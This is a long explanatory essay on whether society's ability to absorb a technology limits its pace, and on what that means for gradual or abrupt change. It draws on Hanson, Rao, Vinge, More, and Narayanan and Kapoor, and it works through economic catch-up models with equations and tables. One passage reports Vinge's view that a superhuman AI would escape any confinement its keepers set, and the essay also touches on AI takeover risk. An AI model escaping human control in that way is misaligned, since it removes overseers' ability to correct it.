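# Whether people who cannot keep pace with a technology can still shape it, and what that means for gradual or abrupt change

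## What does it mean to keep pace with a technology, and to shape it?

A new technology takes time to spread through a society because people have to hear of it, decide to buy it, learn to use it, and rearrange their work, laws and habits around it. Economists, historians and futurists disagree about whether the technology's development has to wait for the people who will use it or can run ahead of them.

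According to the *absorption argument*, a technology cannot advance much faster than people absorb it, which means learning to use it and reorganising work, law and habits around it. Few people buy a technology they cannot absorb, so its makers have little money or reason to develop it further. Change is therefore gradual, and ordinary people keep a say in it. The economist Robin Hanson defends a view of this kind in *Assimilated Futures*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks it is "backwards" to worry that technology will outrun society's ability to adapt, because that ability is one of the main limits on how fast society adopts anything new.

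The *few-users argument* is a reply to this. Some people and firms adapt much faster than others, and if they can pay for the next round of development, the technology can advance without other customers. Everyone else may then encounter it suddenly, in finished form, too late to influence it. A reader replying to Hanson on Overcoming Bias asked what would stop one segment of society from adapting faster than the rest, and whether that segment would be a large enough market to keep development going.

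The disagreement matters most for technologies that can do large-scale harm. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) calls the way civilisation and technology develop together the central problem of the century, because understanding the world more deeply gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. Societies mostly make technologies safe by trial and error. Something goes wrong, people complain, and somebody changes the design or the law. This works only if there is time between the first accident and the worst one, and if the people at risk can get something changed. If the absorption argument is right, they usually have that time. If the few-users argument is right, a technology might become able to do irreversible damage while most of the people exposed to it, including officials, are still getting used to an earlier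 version.

Another of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias granted that the limit might hold for 99 technologies out of 100, but pointed out that the one that escapes it can still do a great deal. This is a serious objection for catastrophic risk, because a rule that usually holds gives little protection against the exception. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, puts the probability of doom from AI at 10% in his blog post *A somewhat delayed annual review*. He attributes most of that risk to human society "shaking apart" as people gain enormous new powers alongside dangerous self-replicating technologies, and less of it to AI systems with the wrong goals.

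### The frontier and the technology in use

The *frontier* is the most advanced version of a technology that exists, whether or not it is on sale. The *technology in use* is the version that ordinary people, firms and institutions work with. The *gap* is the ratio of the frontier to the technology in use, and the *lag* is the number of years the technology in use is behind the frontier.

A firm's lag behind the frontier, measured in years, can stay the same while its gap in capability grows. Suppose a technology's capability doubles every year and a typical firm uses what was the frontier three years ago. The lag is three years and the gap is eightfold (2 × 2 × 2). If capability starts doubling every six months and the firm still trails by three years, the gap becomes 64-fold, because three years now contain six doublings. In general, the gap equals 2 to the power of (lag ÷ doubling time).

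*Keeping pace* means understanding and using a technology soon enough to judge its next step before somebody takes it. It depends on relative speed. Sandberg (2018), writing on the effects of faster computation, observes that if everything sped up equally there would be no change, since people notice speed mostly through some things changing relative to others. A safety agency that needs eighteen months to study a product and write a rule for it keeps pace if manufacturers release a new version every three years, because the rule is in force while the next version is still being designed. If they release one every six months, three newer versions have appeared by the time the rule does, and the agency has lost its influence even though it works as well as before.

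A change is *gradual* if the people it affects have time to respond between steps, and *abrupt* if they don't. A change over ten years can be abrupt for a legislature that needs fifteen years to respond.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists commonly divide the life of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, defines these stages while discussing the work of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Invention is the basic scientific or engineering act of creation. Innovation turns the invention into a useful tool. Diffusion is the broader social process through which many people adopt the tool. Adoption, by contrast, is a single person's or firm's decision to start using it.

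The mobile phone went through invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention ran from 1947, when engineers at Bell Laboratories described a radio network of small cells in which distant cells could reuse the same frequencies, to 1973, when Martin Cooper of Motorola made a call from a handheld prototype. Innovation came when Motorola turned the prototype into a product, which it began selling about ten years later for nearly 4,000 dollars. Diffusion took longer still. In Sweden in the 1980s, hardly anyone but the rich owned a mobile phone, and Swedes called it the "yuppie's teddy bear". By 1998 so many people had one that it no longer carried any social meaning. Absorption continued after that, as employers came to expect staff to answer in the evening and legislators wrote rules about phoning while driving. In 1973 the frontier was a working handset that only one company had, while the technology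 in use was the wired telephone.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan applies the same scheme to AI and splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. His example of a new capability is the large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to generate more text. The matching product is a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with such tools. His example of adaptation, the last stage, is "extreme personalization". He also notes a big gap between models and products, so there can be a long way to go before diffusion begins.

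Economists usually credit the scheme to Joseph Schumpeter, but *In the Shadow of Schumpeter* (2008) argues that he wrote little about the process itself, and that W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at MIT, made it a sequence of steps in the 1940s and 1950s. Economists later called the result the linear model of innovation. Because the model runs in one direction, it leaves out feedback from customers, whose money helps fund the next invention and whose complaints can redirect it. The two arguments differ largely over how strong this feedback is. Slow diffusion holds back the frontier if invention depends on revenue from diffusion, but not necessarily if a few rich buyers, a government or patient investors will pay for it instead.

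### Who has to keep pace

Whether humans can keep pace depends on which people we mean. At least five groups have a stake, and one person can belong to several.

- *Developers* invent the technology and turn it into products. They work closest to the frontier, though even they may be surprised by what they have built.
- *Early users* adopt a version long before most people, and often find uses that the developers did not foresee.
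- *Firms* have to change their work as well as buy a tool, and they answer to competitors who may change first.
- *Governments* need to understand a technology well enough to write and enforce rules, usually without building it themselves.
- *People affected without choosing* live with the results of other people's adoption. They may never buy or use the technology at all.

Hanson's claim is about society as a whole, and his readers pressed him on this point. One of them, on Overcoming Bias, argued that the makers of a change have to sugar-coat it only for the people whose permission they need. His example was the shipping container and the American interstate highway, which together let factories move out of the centres of big cities to almost anywhere in the country. Businesses embraced the change avidly, and nobody softened it for the old cities or their working-class residents, many of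 them Black, because nobody needed their consent. Another reader remarked that a series of "specialized groups" had chosen most of the technology in his own life.

The shipping container shows why a single judgment of whether society kept pace can be misleading. Factory owners and shippers understood the change well and drove it. A dock worker might have understood it just as well and been unable to do anything about it, so people can understand a technology in time without having a say in it.

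### What there is to shape

*Shaping* a technology means changing whether somebody builds it, what it does, who has it or on what terms, in a direction one has chosen. Drivers who together cause a traffic jam affect the road but don't shape it, because they didn't choose that result. Shaping happens at five levels, and different people tend to control each one, as in passenger aviation.

| Level | What people decide | Who mostly decides, in passenger aviation |
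|---|---|---|
| Whether a thing is built | To start, fund or refuse development | Manufacturers, their investors, governments that subsidise them |
| Design | What it does and how safely | Engineers, within certification rules |
| Access | Who gets it | Airlines, through routes and fares |
| Terms of use | Where, when and under what conditions | Aviation authorities, airports, local councils |
| Withdrawal | Whether to take it out of service | Aviation authorities, airlines |

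Aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and the American authority did not let it fly again until November 2020. These officials could not have designed the aircraft and had not decided that Boeing should build it, but they could stop it from flying. A passenger has a little control over access, because they can choose not to fly. A family that lives under the flight path and never boards the aircraft lacks even that control, but it may shape the terms of use by complaining to the council and winning a ban on night flights.

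People can therefore have no say over whether a technology exists but a good deal of say over other aspects of it. Conversely, scientists who choose to develop a weapon decide that it will exist, but may have no say over who later uses it.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, takes an extreme position on these levels. Vinge thought nobody could prevent machines more intelligent than people, because even if every government feared them, the economic and military advantage was so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else built them first. He doubted design as a safeguard, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it weaker than its unrestricted rivals. He also doubted terms of use, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out of any confinement. He still thought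 that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions, much as a small push sets off an avalanche. He wanted researchers to pay more attention to tools that strengthen human minds, such as better links between people and computers.

If competition defeats every restriction on design, as Vinge argued, it would seem to defeat attempts to set the initial conditions too, since those also depend on design and on who goes first. Vinge conceded that the right push might not be clear to anyone in advance.

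### Change in capability and change in people's lives

People often call a technology fast or slow without saying whether they mean changes in its capability or in the lives of the people around it. Either can be gradual while the other is abrupt.

The jet airliner comes close to being a large leap in capability with little change in daily experience. Hanson quotes the writer Venkatesh Rao, who describes travellers sitting in an aluminium tube at 500 miles an hour and feeling nothing that an ancestor could not have felt on a fast chariot or a boat. Rao thinks successful products leave the user's experience nearly unchanged, however radical the engineering. The example is good but narrow, because it covers only the experience of flying. Jets also changed where people take holidays and how quickly an infection crosses an ocean, which passengers do not notice during the flight.

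Conversely, a technology that improves gradually can change people's lives abruptly once it crosses a threshold. Imagine translation software that improves by a small, steady amount every year. For a long time a publisher keeps paying human translators, because the software's errors cost more to fix than the translators charge. When fixing the errors becomes cheaper, the publisher ends the translators' contracts within a month, and they lose their livelihood.

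People can also fail to adapt to a gradual change. Rao's own exception to his rule is obesity. Abundant food arrived before most people knew they could not cope with it, even though supermarkets spread gradually and left plenty of time to respond. The atomic bomb, which one of Hanson's readers offered as a counter-example, is an abrupt case. A government can refuse to use such a weapon, and then nothing changes. It can also use the weapon before anyone has revised the norms of war, and the people of Hiroshima had no time to adapt.

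### Where the question comes from

The modern form of the dispute draws heavily on Vinge's 1993 paper. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such trials faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals, and could build their own successors on ever shorter time scales. The mathematician I. J. Good had called this process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge wrote that, from the human point of view, the result would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

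Vinge expected people to lose control only once machines took over the inventing. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and progress would eventually level off.

In 1998 Hanson sought a stricter examination of the idea than it had received in conversation. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Several of the 13, including Hanson and the philosopher Max More, doubted the predicted speed of change. More expected institutions and economic friction to slow even a superhuman intelligence.

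Vinge still forecast a very fast transition, but in his replies he called a slow one "ever so much safer" and said he hoped for it. In remarks he added to the essay in 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he allowed that whether foresight and planning make any difference may depend on whether the transition takes hours or decades.

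## Does people's ability to absorb a technology limit how fast it changes?

Hanson fits his version of the absorption argument into a single sentence on Overcoming Bias. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A new technology changes a society only as people there adopt it.
2. People adopt a technology only about as fast as they can adapt to it.
3. Therefore technology cannot change a society much faster than the society can adapt.

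Hanson states the limit on adoption and the conclusion but leaves step 1 implicit. He calls adaptation "one of the main constraints" on adoption, so there can be others, such as price. In a note he added to the post, he grants that fundamental features of social life may well change eventually, and doubts only that most of them will have changed in the medium term.

Even if all three steps are true, people might have no say in the change. Showing that they do requires two more claims. The first is that developers depend on ordinary adopters for money, so they have to wait for those adopters before advancing the frontier. The second is that people who have adapted to a technology can also cope with the harm it does. Hanson's sentence contains neither claim, but readers can easily read both into it, because "technology" can mean the frontier or the technology in use, and "adapt" can mean getting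 used to a thing or protecting oneself from it.

A reader on Overcoming Bias objected to the word "backwards". The reader thought Hanson could justify at most the claim that technology is unlikely to change faster than people adapt, which helps little in judging a particular case. This seems right. If most technologies change only as fast as their users can adapt, someone worried about a particular technology has to explain why it would be an exception, but there may well be an explanation.

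### Products that feel familiar

Hanson offers little evidence of his own and relies on *Welcome to the Future Nauseous* (2012), Venkatesh Rao's essay on the blog Ribbonfarm about why people rarely notice the future arriving. Rao thinks people live inside a "manufactured normalcy field", a familiar sense that the present stays much as it was. A new technology enters the field once people can understand it through something they already know. Airlines keep flying familiar by strictly limiting climb rates, bank angles and acceleration, although the aircraft can move far more violently. People met the web as a collection of documents. The smartphone is a handheld computer made to resemble a telephone, and Rao suggests it could have descended from the pocket calculator instead.

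According to Rao, products that break with what people know tend to fail. His example is Google Wave, which combined email, chat and shared documents. Google launched it in 2009 and stopped developing it in 2010. If Rao is right, adaptation limits adoption, as Hanson claims, because people don't buy what they can't fit into their lives. Developers then either redesign the product or drop it.

But the same mechanism can speed up adoption, because users have little to adapt to when designers hide what is new. Rao asks what anyone has learned about flying that isn't a trivial variation on taking the train. If the answer is "almost nothing", the need to adapt did not hold passengers back, and something else, such as ticket prices, determined how fast air travel spread.

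Familiar design also makes it harder for people to judge what comes next. Rao distinguishes instrumental understanding, the ability to use a thing, from appreciative understanding, the ability to make sense of it and explain it to others. Most people can use a smartphone but could not explain how it works or what it does with their data. Keeping pace with a technology takes some appreciative understanding, so a society can adopt one quickly and comfortably without keeping pace with it.

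Rao denied that people can cope with every technology that arrives, though he saw that his account invites that inference. His exception was obesity. People cannot hand the problem of abundant food to specialists, as passengers leave the flying to pilots, because nobody can eat on someone else's behalf. Hanson quotes this passage but doesn't answer it, although his argument suggests that people should not adopt a new diet before they have adapted to it. They did so because eating more takes no training or reorganisation and the harm builds up over decades.

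Rao's evidence is a set of examples he chose knowing how each had turned out, and it is easy to say afterwards that a product failed because it felt strange. The mobile phone fits his rule at its launch but less well later, because people's habits changed a good deal even though each new model resembled the last. One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias estimated that about half the industrialised world spent about an hour a day looking at a phone, and thought people behaved quite differently from ten years before.

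Rao worries less about speed than about a sudden failure of understanding. Each new technology stretches the old metaphors further, and he fears that they will eventually break. People might find, for example, that they can no longer think of the internet as documents and have no other way to understand it. Rao later wrote in *When Business As Usual Ends* that when too much change builds up without people adapting to it, their sense of normality collapses and they feel anxious. In that case people have only postponed absorbing the technology, and a change that was gradual for engineers can be abrupt for everyone else.

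### Fast minds and slow organisations

In 1998 Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's prediction, in which the philosopher Max More reached a conclusion close to Hanson's. More considered the hardest case for the absorption argument, in which machines smarter than people do the inventing.

Max More doubted that machines more intelligent than people would quickly follow machines of human ability, and he doubted even more that they would transform the world within weeks. He argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything outside itself, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their slower pace. He expected that a few such minds would hardly speed up the economy, and that millions working together would bring swift improvements without a sharp break, "a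 Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed to computers, which businesses used for decades before productivity visibly improved, because firms first had to redesign their work around them.

More thought the effects on the world would be continuous even if superhuman intelligence appeared all at once. He wrote that physical change would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) were already available. This exception weakens his case considerably, because machines that can build things and run experiments for themselves need less cooperation from slow organisations.

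Vinge did not answer More directly. *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998) points out that he referred More to his reply to another participant, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that reply, Vinge repeated his comparison between natural selection and human thought. He said computers would simulate possibilities faster than brains can, and he thought it plausible that the resulting progress would look vertical to humans.

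This concerns how fast inventors can work, while More had mainly asked what happens once they have an invention. Simulation helps only where it can replace the real experiment. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years, two for design and eight for trials in patients. If a computer does the design a thousand times faster, the total is still just over eight years. In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of the original time, which cannot fall below 1 − *s* however large *k* gets. The medicine's *s* is 0.2, so its development can become at most 1.25 times faster, whereas a process with an *s* of 0.99 can become almost 100 times faster. More's argument is therefore strong for medicine and weak for work that rarely has to wait for the outside world, such as much of mathematics and programming.

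Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors involved get faster. He objected that growth accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though human brains got no faster, and that computers became enormously faster during the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

In an email debate with Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney answered these objections by saying that computers might so far have been too weak to matter, but that their total power could exceed that of all human brains within a few decades and later be millions of times greater. He also doubted that economic growth was the right measure. He suggested that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, causing a "social shear" in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back,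 and others try to hold society together.

Hanson replied that there had always been many more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb changes had long been a limiting factor on growth. Even if computing power did set the rate of growth, he estimated, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would still be very fast, at about 41% a year. If a parliament took three years to pass a law, the economy would nearly triple in that time.

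Hanson and Finney both expected unused ideas to accumulate. Hanson thought this would do little harm, because an idea that nobody has implemented affects nobody. Finney expected some people to implement the ideas well before others, though whether a small group can do so without the rest is a separate question. Vinge thought the most probable outcome was a very fast transition, and the second most probable was no such transition, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Hanson complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his views about timing, and the exchange did not take the question further.

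More returned to the subject four years later in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), which discussed a projection by Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, that computing power will grow at an ever-increasing rate. More thought the curve might describe the development of new technologies very well, but not necessarily their implementation and effects. As a consultant, he had watched companies buy working software for managing their dealings with customers and fail with it because they had not changed their procedures or their employees' incentives to suit it. He called psychological and cultural factors "future shock absorbers" and expected the slower parts of society to hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil answered that people were adopting technologies faster and faster, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had not slowed the underlying trends.

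More admitted that he could not model these brakes formally. He wrote that they might delay the transition by only a couple of years, or by 20. He also expected them to weaken near the end, once people could fully understand and adjust their own thinking and emotions. Saying that change will be delayed is a much weaker claim than saying it will be gradual. A 20-year delay gives people more warning, but if change is just as fast when it arrives, they have no more time between steps.

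### Speed limits on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that invention, innovation and diffusion each have speed limits, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

Some limits apply to creating new knowledge and products. Finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works takes experiments on people, and societies will not let anyone scale those up quickly. Products that act in the real world also have to learn there. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data and better data improved performance. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how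 much more driving each round could add. The comparison is good evidence for More's point about experiments, since the learning loops were similar and the main difference was how much harm a mistake could do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry or even each firm.

Diffusion has other limits too. An earlier paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will commit a crime. Most of the systems used simple methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it is harder to foresee how a more complex model will fail. They cite a tool from Epic, a maker of medical-records software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening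 reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was relying partly on diagnoses that doctors had made.

The sepsis tool may explain why careful institutions adopt slowly, but it also counts against the idea that they adopt only what they can handle, because hospitals were already using it when its weakness became known.

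Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, and they restated it in a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, they write, not when somebody develops it, so people have many opportunities along the way to shape the results. They think this would be true even of AI systems that improve themselves, because the main obstacles lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. For the same reason, they warned readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 not to count it as evidence for their view, and said that a breakthrough the next day would not count against it. Evidence against their view would have to come from how fast AI spreads and takes effect.

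In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters who expect much faster change reject both main claims, that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

### Adopting a technology and coping with it

Narayanan and Kapoor report in AI as Normal Technology that many readers find the thesis almost tautological and regard it as a very weak claim. How weak it is depends on what "deployed" means. If any use by anyone counts, then AI obviously does no harm before it is deployed, but a single criminal can deploy it in an afternoon. If the word means that firms and institutions have adopted AI and reorganised around it, then deployment is slow, but a good deal of harm can happen before then.

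They accept much of this in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They explain that slow diffusion supports only their claim that AI will change the labour market gradually. An attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. For deliberate misuse, their argument instead depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society can prepare.

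A technology can be available long before people have absorbed it. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most, partly because some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. An attacker needs only that access, while a hospital defending itself has to find money, train staff and replace old systems, which are the slow steps that the absorption argument describes. Slow absorption can therefore increase the danger by slowing defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the organisations at real risk.

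They are more optimistic about the longer run. Programs that find security flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download them, yet they became core tools of defence. But they concede that when malicious programs first spread through the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. So defenders adapted to these attacks, but only after the damage had begun.

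One of Hanson's first readers on Overcoming Bias made a similar point without mentioning AI. Societies restrain theft, fraud and the sale of defective products through laws and informal norms. The reader suggested that people who fear technology will outrun adaptation mean that these restraints will fall behind, which may happen even if everyone finds the new technology easy to use. With identity theft, for example, shoppers and thieves both adapted easily to online payment, but banks and police took much longer to work out how to protect people.

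Another reader on Overcoming Bias noted that a minority can adopt a technology that benefits them in the short term but harms others. Leaded petrol is a large-scale example. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s because it stopped engines from knocking. Drivers had nothing to learn, so their habits did not slow its adoption. The exhaust harmed children near busy roads, including those whose parents had no car, and most countries took half a century or more to phase out leaded petrol.

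The limits on people's ability to adapt reliably slow a technology when its adopters are themselves harmed by adapting badly, and soon enough to make them stop. A factory that installs machines its workers can't operate loses money within months, and other factory owners notice and wait. These limits do less to slow changes in food, where the harm comes decades later, leaded petrol, where much of the harm falls on other people, or cyberattacks, where harming others is the purpose.

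### The frontier and the people who wait

Defenders of the absorption argument claim less about the frontier than they first appear to. Hanson's sentence is about how fast people adopt technologies. His reply to Finney, that there have always been more ideas than people could implement, implies that invention already runs ahead of absorption. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for methods that improve arbitrarily fast, and More allowed for superhuman intelligence that arrives all at once. None of their arguments about the technology in use requires the frontier to slow down.

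People's ability to absorb a technology still limits the effects that require many people and organisations to change how they work, such as higher productivity or the replacement of whole occupations. The evidence for this limit from computers and self-driving cars is fairly strong, and the limit gives workers, firms and legislators some time to respond.

Whether slow absorption also holds back the frontier depends on how far developers rely on money from those same slow adopters.

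## If adoption is slow, does the frontier slow down or does the gap grow?

Since the 1960s economists have had a simple model of the gap between the best technology available and the technology people use. It assumes that nothing else in the economy affects how fast the frontier advances, so in the model slow adoption widens the gap without slowing the frontier.

### A gap that settles

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why education helps economies grow. Their evidence came from American farming, where better educated farmers adopted profitable new techniques earlier because they could tell from farm journals and official advice which ideas were promising. Nelson and Phelps thought less educated farmers were prudent to wait until their better educated friends had succeeded with them.

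They began with a model in which people always use what was the frontier a fixed number of years ago, like the firm in the earlier example that trails by three years while capability doubles. They found this unsatisfactory, because people should move faster when the techniques they have not yet adopted become more profitable. In their more realistic model, the speed of catching up depends on the distance left to cover. If *T* is the frontier and *A* is the technology in use, then

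dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Here φ (phi) is the share of the remaining distance to the frontier that people cover in a year, and it rises with education. The frontier grows at a constant rate λ (lambda). A λ of 0.02 means growth of about 2% a year, while a λ of 1 means the frontier multiplies by about 2.7 every year.

To see where this leads, take the ratio A/T, which is 1 when everyone uses the frontier and close to 0 when nobody comes near it. Catching up raises the ratio by φ(1 − A/T) a year, and the frontier's growth lowers it by λ(A/T) a year. The ratio stops moving when these two effects are equal, which happens at

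A/T = φ/(φ + λ)

When A/T is below φ/(φ + λ), catching up raises it faster than the frontier's growth lowers it, and above that value the reverse is true. The ratio therefore settles at φ/(φ + λ) from any starting point, which means the gap T/A settles at 1 + λ/φ.

In *L* years the frontier multiplies by e^(λL), so the lag is the *L* for which e^(λL) equals the gap. This gives

L = ln(1 + λ/φ)/λ

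Suppose people cover a tenth of the remaining distance each year (φ = 0.1).

| Frontier growth rate λ | Frontier doubles every | Gap T/A | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 1.2 | 9.1 years |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 3 | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 11 | 2.4 years |

People can therefore be fewer years behind the frontier even as the gap in capability grows. With the fastest frontier, they trail by little more than two years, but what they use has only one eleventh of the frontier's capability. Someone who measured only the lag in years would conclude that people were keeping up better. The lag shrinks because people advance more in a year when the gap is larger. If the lag had stayed at 9.1 years while λ rose to 1, as in the fixed-lag model, the gap would be a factor of about 9,000 instead of 11.

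Once the ratio has settled, the technology in use grows as fast as the frontier, at any value of φ above zero. Slow absorption determines how far behind people are, but not how fast their technology eventually changes. This is a problem for the absorption argument, because with λ at 1, the technology ordinary users work with would multiply by 2.7 every year, which few people would call gradual.

They would also get a late warning. Suppose the frontier's growth rate has long been 0.02 and suddenly jumps to 0.2. The technology in use would be growing at only about 0.04 after one year, 0.12 after five and 0.18 after ten. A legislator who watched only what voters were using would at first see a small change, although the frontier's growth rate had risen tenfold.

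Nelson and Phelps drew a more hopeful conclusion, that the return to education is higher when technology advances faster. If φ doubles to 0.2, the gap falls only from 1.2 to 1.1 when λ is 0.02, but from 11 to 6 when λ is 1.

Economists still use the same basic model. In the framework of *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026), countries behind the world frontier adopt its techniques, and those less able to absorb them end up further behind and poorer. In the long run, though, they still grow at the same rate as the frontier.

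### A maximum speed

The catch-up equation doesn't limit how much people can absorb in a year. If the frontier is a thousand times better than what they use, they close a tenth of the gap that year, which makes their technology about a hundred times better. It is hard to believe that a hospital or a tax office could absorb that much improvement so quickly.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this equation with one that has a ceiling. They were studying countries, and measured technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the version with a ceiling, which economists call logistic, the technology in use grows each year at the rate

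g + c(1 − A/T)

Here *g* is the growth followers achieve through their own inventions, and *c* is how strongly they catch up. The bracket cannot exceed 1, so the technology in use cannot grow faster than *g* + *c*.

One reason for a ceiling is that distant technologies are harder to adopt. Benhabib and Spiegel cite work on countries whose mix of labour and capital differs so much from the leader's that the leader's methods do not suit them. The same can happen within a country. A clinic that keeps paper records gains nothing from a program that analyses electronic ones until it digitises its records. Benhabib and Spiegel also mention a comparison with epidemics, in which people adopt a technology after contact with those who already have it, so adoption is slow while adopters are few.

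The ratio settles where the technology in use grows as fast as the frontier, so λ = g + c(1 − A/T), which gives

A/T = 1 − (λ − g)/c

Suppose g = 0.02 and c = 0.10. If the frontier grows at 0.05 a year, people's technology settles at A/T = 0.7, a gap of T/A ≈ 1.4 and a lag of about seven years. If the frontier grows at 0.30, they can't keep up, because their technology never grows faster than 0.12. Eventually the gap doubles about every four years, and people fall about another seven months behind each year.

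Even below the ceiling, a faster frontier now means a longer lag, which is the reverse of the Nelson and Phelps result. When λ rises from 0.08 to 0.11, just under the ceiling, the gap grows from 2.5 to 10 and the lag from more than 11 years to 21. A small acceleration affects people close to their limits much more than people well within them.

In a 2002 draft of their chapter, Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using years of schooling to measure people's ability to adopt. In their equation, an exponent of 1 gives the version with a ceiling and an exponent of −1 gives the one without. Their main estimates of the exponent were 2.3 and 3.2, not reliably different from 1 and probably above zero. When they used average schooling over the whole period instead of schooling in 1960, the estimates were close to 1 but too imprecise to rule out zero.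 The data therefore favour the version with a ceiling, but not conclusively.

Benhabib and Spiegel also calculated how much schooling a country needed in 1960 to catch up with the United States, which was an average of 1.78 years per adult. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 did fall further behind over the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they estimated the threshold from growth over the same 35 years, and they say themselves that it is not a formal test. By 1995 they found only four countries still below a slightly higher threshold: Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger. The equation's prediction that a country will be left behind permanently holds only while its *g* and *c* stay the same, and most of these countries had raised theirs by educating people.

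Stokey's model of a developing economy in *Catching Up and Falling Behind* also has two possible outcomes. The economy either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a minimal level of technology that does not depend on where the frontier is. The outcome depends on the economy's policies and where it starts.

All of this evidence concerns whole countries and a leading country whose productivity grew by no more than a percent or two a year. It gives some reason to think there is a limit to how fast people can absorb a technology, but we can't use it to estimate that limit for a technology that improves by 30% a year or more.

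In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be slow even if its methods improve arbitrarily fast. In the long run this is true only if there is a ceiling, because otherwise the technology in use ends up growing as fast as the frontier. A ceiling prevents people's working lives from changing faster than g + c allows, but the same assumption lets the gap grow without end, unless slow adoption slows the frontier too.

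### A frontier that depends on its users

None of these equations can show whether slow adoption slows the frontier, because they all treat the frontier's growth rate, λ, as fixed. Nelson and Phelps acknowledged this and described their models as "excessively simple". The assumption is reasonable for one farmer or one small country. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), for example, applies the catch-up equation to a country without its own AI industry, whose firms use a foreign language model through a web page. What those firms do hardly affects the global frontier. The assumption is much less reasonable for the world as a whole, because someone has to pay for the research.

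In *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2021), firms choose whether to invent, adopt or do neither. In the long run, the whole economy grows as fast as its fastest innovators. Invention widens the gap between the best and worst firms, and adoption narrows it. Adoption affects growth only by changing the incentive to invent. Adopters may pay the inventor for a licence, which makes invention more profitable. The option of adopting later also changes what a firm gains by inventing now, and a firm that can copy easily may wait. So easier adoption does not necessarily speed up the frontier.

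A small addition to the Nelson and Phelps model makes it possible to compare the two sides of the dispute. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not estimated from anything. Let the frontier's growth depend on how close people are to it:

λ = a + b(A/T)

Here *a* is how fast the frontier would advance with no ordinary users, on other funding, and *b* is the extra speed it would gain if everyone used the latest version.

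Nelson and Phelps's steady state says that A/T = φ/(φ + λ). Putting this into the new equation and multiplying out gives

λ² + (φ − a)λ − φ(a + b) = 0

which has one positive solution,

λ = ½[a − φ + √((a + φ)² + 4bφ)]

With b = 1, the results are as follows.

| Speed without ordinary users, a | Speed of absorption, φ | Frontier growth λ | Gap T/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
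| 1 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 11.8 |
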